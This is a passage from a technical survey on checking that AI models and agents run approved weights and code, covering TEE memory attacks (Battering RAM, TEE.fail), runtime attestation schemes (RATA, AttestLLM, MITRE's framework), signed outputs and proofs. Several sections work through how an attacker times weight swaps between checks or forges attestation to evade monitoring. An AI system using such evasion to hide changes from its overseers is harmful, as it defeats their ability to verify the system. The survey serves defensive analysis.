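The processor must also protect n from the attacker. It can't hold the counters for every memory block on the chip, so it keeps them in ordinary memory under a hash tree and stores only the root internally. Intel's first version of SGX, its older TEE for single programs, did this for a small area of memory. Intel dropped the tree in later server processors, which protect far more memory.

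SEV-SNP doesn't use such a tree either. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), SEV-SNP hardware prevents a malicious hypervisor from remapping or replaying memory pages. It controls access at the processor, which a hypervisor has to write through but a person with a device attached to the memory can bypass. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is therefore too broad when it defines a TEE's integrity as hardware detection of all tampering "by replay, corruption, or remapping".

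An attacker can sometimes also restore old data without physical access. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes CacheWarp, a software attack on SEV-SNP that discarded a virtual machine's recent changes in the processor's cache, so the machine continued with the older values.

### A memory check that passes only at boot

Access control depends on each protected address mapping to its own location in memory. Two addresses that map to the same location are called aliases. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains that software can use an alias outside the protected range to reach protected memory without the range check detecting it.

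The BadRAM attack created aliases by making a memory module report a false size to the processor. AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the machine boots. *Battering RAM* (2025), by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, showed how to get past that check with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory module. The board, which cost about $50 to build, leaves every address unchanged while the machine boots. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board starts redirecting some addresses.

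This is a check-to-use gap in the memory hardware. If φ_t(a) is the physical location that address a reaches at time t, the boot check establishes

φ_boot(a₁) ≠ φ_boot(a₂) for any two different addresses,

but the protection needs this to hold at every later t.

With the interposer, the researchers could put a backdoor in an SEV-SNP virtual machine that still passed attestation. On Intel's server version of SGX, they could read and write protected data in plain form. Intel uses a spare bit in the error-correcting memory to record whether protected software wrote each piece of memory. But the bit doesn't show which protected program wrote it, and all protected programs share an encryption key, so an attacker can get around the check with a protected program of their own. The interposer was built for DDR4 memory, which is older than the DDR5 in current servers.

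### Stolen attestation keys

TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025, works on DDR5 memory. Its interposer cost under $1,000 and only records the traffic between processor and memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. The researchers could work out a secret key by looking for repeated values while a program used it. On Intel machines, they obtained a key that attestation depends on and could then forge TDX quotes.

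Someone who has the signing key can sign any measurements with any nonce. They can run an altered model on an ordinary computer and answer each request with a newly signed quote containing the approved measurements and that request's nonce. Clients rely on the same kind of signature for Tinfoil's root hash and WhatsApp's logged images. Disk checks and read-only pages still protect a server that has them, but the client can't tell that server from a forged one.

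A forged CPU quote also undermines GPU attestation, because the client relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU and send it the right weights. TEE.fail used this to make AI workloads appear to run under NVIDIA's confidential computing when they had no such protection.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD uses this seed to derive the keys that sign attestation reports, one for each security patch level. An attacker with the seed could presumably derive the key for the newest level while the machine ran old firmware. WhatsApp's app now reads the patch level from the certificate for that key, so this attack would get past that fix.

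### What physical access means in practice

Intel and AMD told the researchers that attacks on the memory bus are outside their products' threat models. AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail.

That position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre and worries about hackers, other customers or remote administrators, none of whom can attach a board to the memory. It is much less reasonable when the client wants protection from the operator, as in the WhatsApp audit, because the operator owns the building and can open the machines. A service that pays strangers to host models has the same problem, and the cost of an interposer won't deter those hosts.

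Guards at the operator's data centre don't stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its attestation key at home, and using that key to impersonate any service whose clients accept reports from every genuine processor. WhatsApp's app did accept them when the auditors examined it. A client can instead accept reports only from processors that an inspector has seen in a guarded building, but it then has to trust the inspector and whoever keeps the list of approved processors.

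## Checking again while the system runs: RATA, AttestLLM and MITRE's framework

If nothing prevents a change to a model's weights or an agent's code, the operator can still try to detect it by checking again while the system runs. Repeated checks work well against a change that stays in place, but badly against an attacker who restores the approved bytes before the next check, as the malware on the energy sensors did before each scheduled attestation.

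### A ten-second swap and a 60-second check

Spina and colleagues recommend repeating runtime checks every 60 seconds by default. Suppose each check takes a snapshot of some memory, and an attacker changes that memory for ten seconds and then restores it. If the swap starts at a random moment, a check falls within it with probability 10/60, or one in six. For a swap of d seconds and a check every T seconds,

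P(seen) = d/T if d < T, and 1 otherwise.

An attacker who repeats the swap takes a greater risk. Ten swaps at unrelated random moments all escape with probability (5/6)¹⁰, about 16%.

An attacker who knows the schedule can start the swap just after one check and restore the memory before the next, so no check detects it. Malware on the same machine could learn the schedule by watching the checks run. Spina and colleagues also want operators to publish the interval so verifiers can judge how old the evidence is.

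Random timing would help. If checks come at unpredictable moments, once a minute on average, they catch a ten-second swap about 15% of the time (1 − e^(−10/60)), no matter when the swap starts. This assumes the attacker can't notice a check beginning and restore the original bytes before the check reads them.

Checking a large memory also takes time. The checking program hashes one block after another, so an attacker can restore a block just before the program reads it, or alter one it has already read. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon explain that small devices prevent this by letting no other software run during a check, and larger ones can lock the memory until the check ends.

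Checking more often leaves less time for ordinary work. To catch every swap that lasts d seconds, the machine can't work for longer than d seconds between checks. If each check takes c seconds and nothing else runs meanwhile, the share of time left for work is at most

d / (d + c).

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon apply this to a small processor running at 8 MHz. Checking 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or nearly half a second. If malware needs a million cycles to do its work and erase itself, catching it every time leaves less than 22% of the processor's time for the device's job. Some malware, such as code that switches a connected machine on or off, would need far fewer cycles.

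Gan and Ghodsi's measurements suggest that a GPU could hash 140 GB of weights in roughly two seconds. A server that paused for each check would have 83% of its time left for other work if it had to catch every swap lasting ten seconds, but less than 5% if it had to catch every one lasting a tenth of a second.

### RATA and its definition of TOCTOU security

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's design, RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), has hardware record when the memory last changed, which removes the need to choose an interval between checks. It is for microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and appliances, which typically have about 64 KB of addressable memory.

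They define the security they want as a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier chooses a start time t₀.
2. The attacker controls all the software on the device and can run its attestation function at will.
3. At a later time t_att, the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the response as proof of the approved contents M, although the program memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t_att.

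A design is TOCTOU-secure if any attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation fails this test because the attacker can restore M just before t_att. Regular self-checks also fail because the attacker can make a change and undo it between two checks.

### Recording the last write

In the clock-based version of RATA, a small circuit monitors the signals through which the processor and other components write to memory. When a write reaches program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a field called LMT, for "latest modification time". No software can change this field, and any attempt to do so resets the device.

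Attestation covers the memory that holds LMT, so the device's secret key authenticates LMT along with the code. The verifier accepts a response only if the code matches the approved code and LMT is earlier than t₀. Malware that restores the original code has to write to program memory, and the circuit records that write.

Someone could also reprogram the device through a cable, but that requires a restart, and RATA updates LMT at every restart. A restart that changes nothing would therefore also look like a possible change.

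Few microcontrollers have a secure clock synchronized with the verifier's, so the challenge-based version uses the verifier's clock instead. After a write to program memory, the circuit waits for the verifier's next request and stores that request's challenge in LMT. If program memory hasn't changed since the previous request, LMT keeps its old value.

For example, a verifier sends challenge c₁ on Monday, after installing new software, and the device stores c₁. On Tuesday it sends c₂, and the response still contains c₁, so the code hasn't changed since Monday's check. If malware is added and removed on Tuesday night, Wednesday's response contains the new challenge, c₃, instead of c₁.

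The device must confirm that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise, the malware could restore the code, send c₁ itself and set LMT back to the value the verifier expects. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge.

The two versions give the verifier different information. Suppose a utility checks a meter at midnight, malware replaces the meter's code at 02:00 and restores the original at 05:00, and the utility checks again the following midnight.

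| Type of attestation | What the utility learns | Readings it should discard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The code is correct now | None, so three hours of false readings remain |
| RATA with a clock | The code is correct and last changed at 05:00 | Midnight to 05:00 |
| RATA with challenges | The code is correct but changed since the last check | The whole day |

Even the clock-based version can't show that the malware arrived at 02:00, because LMT holds only the latest write.

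### Verification and cost

RATA extends VRASED, an earlier attestation system whose hardware and software had already been verified. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon used a model checker to confirm that the new circuits follow their rules. The clock-based circuit must follow two rules: software can't write to LMT, and LMT changes exactly when program memory does. The challenge-based circuit must follow three. A written proof shows that anyone who could win the game against a device that follows these rules could also forge VRASED's responses.

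The model checker worked on an automatic translation of the circuit's source code. That leaves less room for error than in the proof for SecVisor, where the researchers wrote the model by hand. The proof for the circuit still assumes that the processor works as specified and that the attacker can't alter the hardware, cause faults in it or extract its key.

The prototype uses an open-source version of the MSP430, a common microcontroller, on a reconfigurable chip. With VRASED included, the clock-based version needed 1.4% more logic units and 1.4% more registers than the plain microcontroller. The challenge-based version needed 3.8% more logic units and 4.8% more registers.

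RATA can also make checks faster. If the verifier already knows what the memory contains, the device only has to authenticate the 32-byte LMT. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes about 50 milliseconds on a device with 8 KB of program memory, compared with a second for the full check.

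A verifier can combine the records of several devices, which helps against malware that moves between them to avoid each check. Suppose three devices have been unchanged since 08:00, 09:00 and 09:30, and the verifier sent its requests at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. All three then had approved code from 09:30 to 10:00. An operator who spreads a model over several servers would want the same kind of evidence.

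### Why RATA doesn't transfer directly to servers and GPUs

A microcontroller of this kind runs its code directly from program memory at fixed physical addresses, so one circuit can detect every write that could change the code. On a server, a compromised kernel can redirect the program's addresses to other memory that holds altered weights, and a record of writes to the approved memory would not show the change.

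RATA also covers only program memory. The microcontrollers can't run code from data memory, so malware has to enter program memory to run. On a server, the weights, scripts and prompts are data. A designer could extend the record to the weights of a fixed model, but much of an agent's data changes during ordinary work.

To monitor weights on a GPU, RATA's circuit would have to be inside the GPU, where only the manufacturer can put it. It would also miss Rowhammer's bit flips, which happen without a write to the weights. RATA's threat model excludes such flips.

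A hypervisor could imitate part of RATA by logging every attempted write to model weights in ordinary memory. If it can detect these writes, it can also block them, and it can block them all because a fixed model's weights don't need to change. Logging is more useful for memory that must stay writable, such as an agent's settings.

### AttestLLM: checking a few layers at a time

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of intermediate numbers, called activations, into another. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly checks a random selection of these layers on a phone or similar device. The system is meant to protect the device's manufacturer against a reseller who replaces the installed model with an unauthorised one.

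AttestLLM doesn't compare digests. Before selling the device, the manufacturer adjusts the weights so that each layer carries a watermark, a hidden pattern of about 20 bits on average. For layer i, the check is

Pᵢ(Lᵢ(a)) = Bᵢ

where Lᵢ is the layer, a is a secret test input, Pᵢ is a secret calculation that turns the layer's output into bits, and Bᵢ is the expected pattern.

The model runs in ordinary memory, and the checking program runs in a protected virtual machine. By default, a timer in that machine starts a round of checks every 100 tokens. The checking program copies the selected layers into protected memory, runs the test inputs through them and compares the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

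Zhang and colleagues describe in two ways how layers are selected. In one passage, software outside the protected machine samples them, while elsewhere the protected machine chooses them. The security argument requires the protected machine to choose, because an attacker who chose the layers could always pick unaltered ones.

On an eight-core Arm processor, the checks increased the time per token by 9.3% on average for models with 4-bit weights and by 8.3% for models with 8-bit weights. Energy use rose by about 7%. Running the whole model inside protected memory instead increased the time per token by 473% and 626%, respectively.

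### The chance of escaping

Let N be the number of layers, m the number that an attacker has altered, and k the number that AttestLLM checks per round. The probability that r rounds all miss the altered layers is

P(escape) = [C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

For Llama3-8B, a model with 32 layers, AttestLLM checks four per round. If one layer is altered, the probability of missing it in a round is 28/32, or 0.875:

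| Rounds | Tokens produced | Chance that one altered layer escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 2% |

On average, AttestLLM needs eight rounds to select the altered layer, and by then the model has generated 800 tokens. An attacker who needs only one short answer from the altered model would probably succeed. The manufacturer can save time by choosing a longer interval, but with a round every 500 tokens, one altered layer would go undetected in 77% of 1,000-token conversations.

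Zhang and colleagues calculate a much lower escape rate of 0.35% after ten rounds, because they assume the attacker alters four of the 32 layers. All of these figures also depend on the altered layers staying in place and always failing the watermark check.

### What the detection results cover

To test the watermark, Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of Llama3-8B on other text. All four failed the check and the other 28 passed. When they retrained the whole model, all 32 layers failed. They also tested unwatermarked versions of six models, and none of the layers passed.

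These tests show that the check can detect a retrained layer once AttestLLM has selected it. The escape rates come from the formula, and the paper reports no trial in which an attacker tried to avoid live checks.

The watermark could also miss smaller edits. Retraining the whole model changed only about three of the 20 bits that each layer produces, leaving 85% correct. An edit to a few weights might leave all 20 correct. A digest would detect even a single changed bit, and the protected machine would need to store only a few bytes per layer. Zhang and colleagues compare AttestLLM with running the model in protected memory, but not with hashing the same randomly chosen layers. Adding the watermark also changes the weights, so the model on the device no longer matches any digest its original publisher released.

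Random selection doesn't help against an attacker who restores the layers before each round, and a round every 100 tokens is easy to predict. For this case, AttestLLM relies on a hypervisor that tracks the model's memory pages and stops the model if anything modifies them. If this tracking works, it detects a swap regardless of when the checks happen. Zhang and colleagues trust the operating system to report which pages hold the weights, and they present no test of the tracking.

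### MITRE's three layers of evidence

MITRE's framework (Spina et al.), written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, is for servers in TEEs. It specifies what operators should check, but the public draft of May 2026 contains no experiments. A program inside the TEE, or in a more privileged part of the same protected machine, compares the evidence with approved values. Only its signed verdict leaves the machine, so the client has to trust that program.

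The framework sorts the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | Usual time of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with approved firmware? | Signed reports from the processor and GPU | Start-up |
| Image | Did the approved software load? | Digests of containers, signatures, IMA's log of loaded files | Start-up, and when containers start or change |
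| Runtime | Has the system stayed uncompromised? | Kernel tables, new programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

The runtime layer contains two kinds of evidence, which differ in how well they reveal a short swap. For the kernel, the checking program hashes tables that determine which code runs when a program requests a kernel service. Each hash reflects a table only at the moment it is checked, so an attacker who alters a table for ten seconds has a five in six chance of avoiding detection, and can avoid it every time by making the change between checks.

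For applications, software in the kernel records events such as a program starting or opening a connection. A program that ran for ten seconds would still appear in the next batch of evidence, much as RATA records a write that malware has since reversed. In the example where the agent's tool definition changed at 09:05, the new connection to an outside server would be visible if the operator had listed the permitted addresses. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably suppress these records.

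Model weights belong to the image layer, and the framework checks them by authenticated encryption as the server decrypts them. The 60-second cycle doesn't check them again. An approved program could change the weights in memory without starting a new process, opening a connection or modifying the kernel's tables, so the change could last for weeks without affecting any of the required evidence.

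### Gaps that MITRE acknowledges

Spina and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that change only a program's data, which would include an attack on weights in memory. GPU manufacturers don't yet offer a standard way to monitor what happens in GPU memory, and the draft leaves this to future work.

The kernel checks can also miss changes in the kernel's behaviour. For debugging, Linux lets a sufficiently privileged user attach code to many kernel functions while the system runs. This code can redirect the kernel without changing the tables that the checks hash. The authors recommend listing all such attachments and require operators who don't to disclose the gap.

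Application monitoring detects only behaviour that differs from the expected pattern, so an intruder could hide stolen data in connections that the operator permits. The draft also acknowledges that IMA can miss scripts and generated code.

The draft lists a "TOCTOU Swap" of the software image as a threat and proposes tying the attestation report to the key for the client's encrypted connection, as Omega does. That doesn't stop software in the attested machine from changing after the report, because the key can stay the same.

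### Missing reports and failed checks

An attacker might block the reports instead of falsifying them. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a machine as failed if it sends no evidence for twice the normal interval, which would give an attacker up to two minutes at the default setting. They also recommend letting verifiers request a check at any time. These requests could make the timing of checks less predictable, though malware could still react to them.

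A server can follow the framework without running these repeated checks. The operator can provide only platform evidence, or only platform and image evidence, but has to disclose which layers are active. A client who wants runtime checks has to confirm that the disclosure lists them before relying on a "pass".

After a failed check, a key server withdraws the machine's access to encryption keys, and the operator replaces the machine. Spina and colleagues write that the workload then "effectively becomes inert", which may be true of a program that needs a key for each piece of data. But a model server that has already decrypted its weights can keep answering requests until somebody stops it or blocks its connections.

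## Evidence tied to each output instead of to the load

A periodic check examines the weights in storage or memory, and it can miss a swap that somebody reverses in time. A customer may care more about whether one particular answer came from the approved model. Let M_W(q) be the answer that a model with weights W computes for the request q. Evidence about an answer y should then establish

H(W) = h and y = M_W(q), for the same W.

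A load-time report shows only that the model had the verified weights when it was loaded. Evidence tied to an output must also show that those same weights produced it. If it does, swapping the weights after the check makes verification fail. A trusted execution environment can sign a statement that the verified weights produced the output, a cryptographic proof can establish this without trusted hardware, or a verifier can rerun the request on its own copy of the weights.

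### PAL\*M: signed results from a trust domain

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that signs statements about what a language model did. It runs in an Intel TDX trust domain with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. For a single question, it works in four steps:

1. The requester sends the question, the name of the operation and a challenge.
2. The program reads the model, the tokenizer and the question into protected memory and hashes them there.
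3. It runs the model and hashes the answer.
4. It puts the results into the part of the TDX quote that the caller can fill in, and Intel's quoting software signs the quote.

The signed statement covers

operation, challenge, H(question), H(model), H(tokenizer), H(answer), GPU report

The quote has only 64 bytes for this, enough for only two SHA-256 digests, so the program presumably inserts a digest of the whole list. The requester can pass the quote on, and an auditor can check it months later.

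An operator could still run the same question several times and show only the answer it likes best, since every run produces a valid quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest countering this with challenges that expire quickly, or with a quote that covers a whole conversation by including a digest of all earlier questions and answers.

They timed single questions and conversations of 50 questions, with and without the measurements:

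| Model | One question, without | One question, with | 50 questions, without | 50 questions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 227.0 s | 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 471.2 s | 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s | 29.9 s | 232.7 s | 249.4 s |

A single question to Llama therefore took three times as long, and the conversation took 13% longer. The paper's summary gives the overhead for common operations as under 11%. That is slightly too low even by the paper's own method, which divides the extra time by the total time and gives 11.4% for the Llama conversation.

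Hashing took up nearly all the extra time. Producing the signed reports took about a second or less, while hashing Llama's 15 GB took about 27 seconds. At that speed, hashing a 140 GB model would take over four minutes, though Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing would be much faster.

Hashing took 27 seconds for one question and 28 seconds for 50, so the program evidently hashed the weights once per conversation. The quote for the last answer therefore relies on the weights not having changed since that hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host but can't get into the trust domain or the GPU. The isolation protects the hashed copy from that attacker, and replacing the file on disk afterwards has no effect. The quote would not reveal a change made by software inside the trust domain.

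They also verified the protocol with Tamarin, the program also used for Omega. Their Tamarin model represents the operation as a function that always returns the correct output for its inputs. The proof therefore rules out forged and mismatched quotes, but it can't cover changes to the weights during the computation.

### Hashing data as the program reads it

PAL\*M addresses the check-to-use gap more directly when it measures training data. A large dataset stays on the host's disk, and the training program reads its records in random order. Hashing the whole dataset first would leave the same gap as Li and colleagues' path loader, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

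Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record when the program reads it, and multiply the results:

D = h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(d_n ‖ n) mod p

Here dᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset, h turns each record and its position into a large number, and p is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the numbers are multiplied in. If the host returns record 7 when the program asks for record 3, the program hashes record 7 with the number 3, and D changes.

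This exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it, because the program trains on an altered record before anyone can compare the final D with the expected value. Hashing each record took about 2.5 milliseconds, which added 1% to 2% to the time for fine-tuning but 60% to that for preparing a dataset, where the program does little other work on each record.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues also suggest using it for model weights that stay on disk. A server reads such weights again for each token, so it would need a new product for every pass through the model.

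### One start-up hash and many signatures

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the same kind of hardware for a service that answers questions about several parties' private data. For example, hospitals could ask which drug classes they all prescribe without showing each other their records. One model writes the answer, a second checks it for private details, and a third rewrites it if necessary. Each step gets its own signature, so a client can also verify that the answer went through the privacy check.

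At start-up, the service hashes the weights and signs the digest:

σ_M = Sign(H(W), nonce)

For each answer y, it then signs

σ_y = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

where π is the system prompt and σ_in is a signed digest of the private input. The second formula contains σ_M, which the service computed at start-up, and doesn't read W again.

Suppose the service hashes the approved weights W₀ at 09:00. At 09:30, an intruder who controls the GPU driver changes them to W₁. A client asks a question at 09:31. The service computes the answer with W₁ but signs it together with the digest of W₀. The signature is valid and the digest matches the approved one, so the client's check passes.

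Duddu and He write that tampering with the model invalidates the signature on the answer. This is true if someone edits the signed digest, but overwriting the weights in memory does not change the digest. Their threat model excludes the intruder in this example because it assumes that all parties trust what happens inside the TEE.

Because of the signature, the host can't change the question, the prompt or the answer without detection, and the operator can't later deny that the service produced the answer. For the weights, however, a client has to rely on the same isolation as with a load-time report.

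Duddu and He hash the weights only once because hashing is slow. Hashing Ministral-8B took 58 seconds, while answering a question with it and checking the answer for private details took about 10.5, so a fresh hash for each answer would have made the process take more than six times as long. Signing takes much less time. In the question-answering tests, a hardware quote for each batch of requests added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. The service can also create a signing key in the trust domain's memory, have the hardware attest to it once, and use it for all later answers, which reduced the overhead to 0.005% or less. However, anyone who can read that memory could copy the key and sign answers from any model.

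If a GPU could hash the weights quickly, it could do so for every answer, but the weights could still change between the hash and the computation. Both systems also depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and signing keys, and attackers have extracted signing keys from some processors.

### Proving that a program ran

A cryptographic proof of execution doesn't depend on the machine that ran the program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to identify AI agents. An agent normally proves its identity by signing messages with a private key, but someone who steals the key can sign the output of any program. In this system, a digest of the agent's code is part of its identity, and the agent has to prove that this code produced its output.

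The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a simulated processor that can prove what it computed without revealing private inputs. It works as follows:

1. The agent's user computes a commitment C_P, in effect a digest, to the program P and registers it on a public blockchain.
2. The agent's computer runs P in the zkVM and records the state of the simulated processor after every instruction.
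3. The zkVM expresses the processor's rules as equations and computes a proof that the recorded states satisfy them.
4. A verifier checks the proof against C_P and the public inputs and output, without running P.

A valid proof establishes that

P(x_public, x_private) = y and Commit(P) = C_P.

Both statements are about the same P, so nobody has to assume the program stayed unchanged after a check. If an attacker alters an instruction in memory, the recorded states no longer follow from the committed program. The attacker can't construct a valid proof of a false result, except with negligible probability, even if they control the kernel, the hypervisor and the memory chips. The verifier must still trust the mathematics of the proof system and the software that implements it.

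The altered program can still run and send a payment. It just can't provide a proof that the approved program decided to send it.

An agent's work consists of many steps, and separate proofs could be rearranged or replayed. Each new computation in Binding Agent ID therefore also verifies the proof of the step before, and the last proof covers the whole conversation. Lin and colleagues timed a prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

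| Step | Running the program | Computing the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the agent's settings | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of the conversation | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

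Computing a proof took roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running the program, while checking one took less than a tenth of a second. In the measurements, the proof grew by about 250 KB with each step, although according to the paper's appendix its size stays constant however long the conversation is.

### What the proof leaves out

The agent in this system sends its prompts to a language model on another company's server, so C_P doesn't cover the model's weights. The proof is meant to show that the reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's. If OpenAI changed the model behind that server, the proof would still be valid.

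Even the origin of the reply is less certain than Lin and colleagues claim. They check the encrypted connection inside the zkVM, including the server's certificate and the authentication tag on the reply. But in TLS, the standard protocol for such connections, the server signs only the opening exchange. Both sides then protect the data with shared keys. Someone who controls the agent's computer has those keys and can use them to give a false reply a valid tag. To prevent this, a third party has to hold part of the key or observe the connection. Lin and colleagues don't include such a party in the protocol they describe.

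The user check has a similar weakness. The zkVM proves that a new scan of the user's face is similar enough to a stored one, but the agent's computer supplies both. An attacker with the stored scan could apparently submit it as the new scan too. A proof shows only that the program processed its inputs correctly, so the verifier needs other evidence that the inputs were genuine.

### The cost of proving a language model's answer

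To cover the weights, the prover has to show that

M_W(q) = y and Commit(W) = C_W.

A proof of each output's computation would expose any swap that affected the answer, including a bit flip in GPU memory, but producing it takes a lot of computation. A dense model with eight billion weights performs about 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token, and the proof has to account for all of them. If proving took 2,000 times as long as running the model, as in the agent prototype, a two-second answer would need more than an hour. Proof systems designed for neural networks are faster because they can prove a large matrix multiplication without checking each operation separately.

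*Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan's slide presentation on PAL\*M and its predecessor, reports that proving one language-model inference takes about 13 minutes. That figure comes from a 2024 paper, so it is a poor guide to the newest systems. Asokan is also one of PAL\*M's developers and uses the figure to argue for trusted hardware.

In 2026, Duddu and He still considered that cryptographic methods required too much computation. But the figures they cite, such as about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, are for methods that keep the question secret from the computer processing it, which a proof of correct execution doesn't have to do.

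Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while language models normally use floating-point numbers. The operator therefore usually has to convert the model first, and the client has to approve the converted version, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer by repeating the computation. The verifier needs the complete input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the settings, but it doesn't need a special processor or a proof from the server. If the server picks tokens at random, the verifier also needs the random numbers the server used.

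The server must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could use the approved weights for the checked answers and different weights for the rest.

Checking an answer takes less time than generating it. A model generates tokens one at a time and reads all its weights for each one. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together and compare each one with what the trusted model would have produced.

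If the verifier checks a random share s of the answers and the altered weights affected k of them, the probability that it checks at least one affected answer is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 1%, the chance of checking at least one affected answer is 1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. Sampling is therefore well suited to catching an operator who uses a cheaper model for weeks, but would probably miss one fraudulent payment.

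Rerunning a sample of outputs can miss a model that someone has altered to misbehave only on rare inputs. The altered model gives the same answers as the approved model on all other inputs, so the verifier can detect the alteration only if the sample includes one of the rare cases.

The verifier needs access to the weights. A customer can rerun a public model, but the owner of a private one would have to give the weights to an auditor or run the verifier's copy in a TEE.

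### Numerical differences and the smallest detectable change

Two honest machines can give different answers, because computers round the results of floating-point calculations. The number format bfloat16, for example, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and often the number of requests they are processing together. A different order usually changes the result only slightly, but if two tokens have almost the same score, that can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then be different, because the model continues from that token.

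When Li and colleagues compared a CPU with a GPU, a verifier that treated every difference as tampering would have wrongly flagged an honest server in 22.5% of dialogues.

Comparing scores works better than comparing text. Suppose the server always picks the token with the highest score, and rounding changes any score by at most ε. On the verifier's machine, the token c that an honest server picked must then satisfy

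max_j z_j − z_c ≤ 2ε

where z_j is the verifier's score for token j. The factor of two allows for rounding that raised the score of c and lowered the score of its rival.

This limit also determines what an attacker can do unnoticed. If ε is 0.01 and the verifier's scores are 8.00 for "approve" and 7.99 for "reject", it has to accept either word. Altered weights pass the check if they only change choices between tokens whose scores differ by at most ε.

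A verifier can detect smaller changes by counting mismatches over many answers. Suppose an honest server's text differs from the verifier's in 22.5% of dialogues, as in the comparison by Li and colleagues, and altered weights increase that share. The table gives the approximate number of dialogues needed to keep the false-alarm and miss rates at 1% each, using the standard formula for comparing a proportion with a known value.

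| Mismatches with altered weights | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 |
| 30% | 740 |
| 25% | 6,300 |
| 23% | 152,000 |

A lower-precision copy of the model, which Tinfoil's customers want to rule out, could be hard to detect this way because its effects resemble rounding.

The verifier can reduce mismatches that occur without any tampering by using the same GPU model, software and number format as the server. If the operator also fixes the order of additions, the results can match exactly, and a single different token is then enough to show that something changed. Fixing the order may slow the server.

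### Waiting for the check before acting

Proofs and reruns expose a swap after the model has produced its answer, but a recipient can wait for the check to finish before acting on the answer. A bank could refuse an agent's payment order until it had a valid proof, and a 40-second delay would often be acceptable for a payment. The bank could also have a second machine rerun every payment decision instead of a sample, and send any decision the two machines disagreed on to a person. Rerunning every decision would at most roughly double the computing needed for those decisions.

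The Trusted Model Environment would also sign an answer produced by altered weights, so waiting for its signature would not stop a payment based on that answer.
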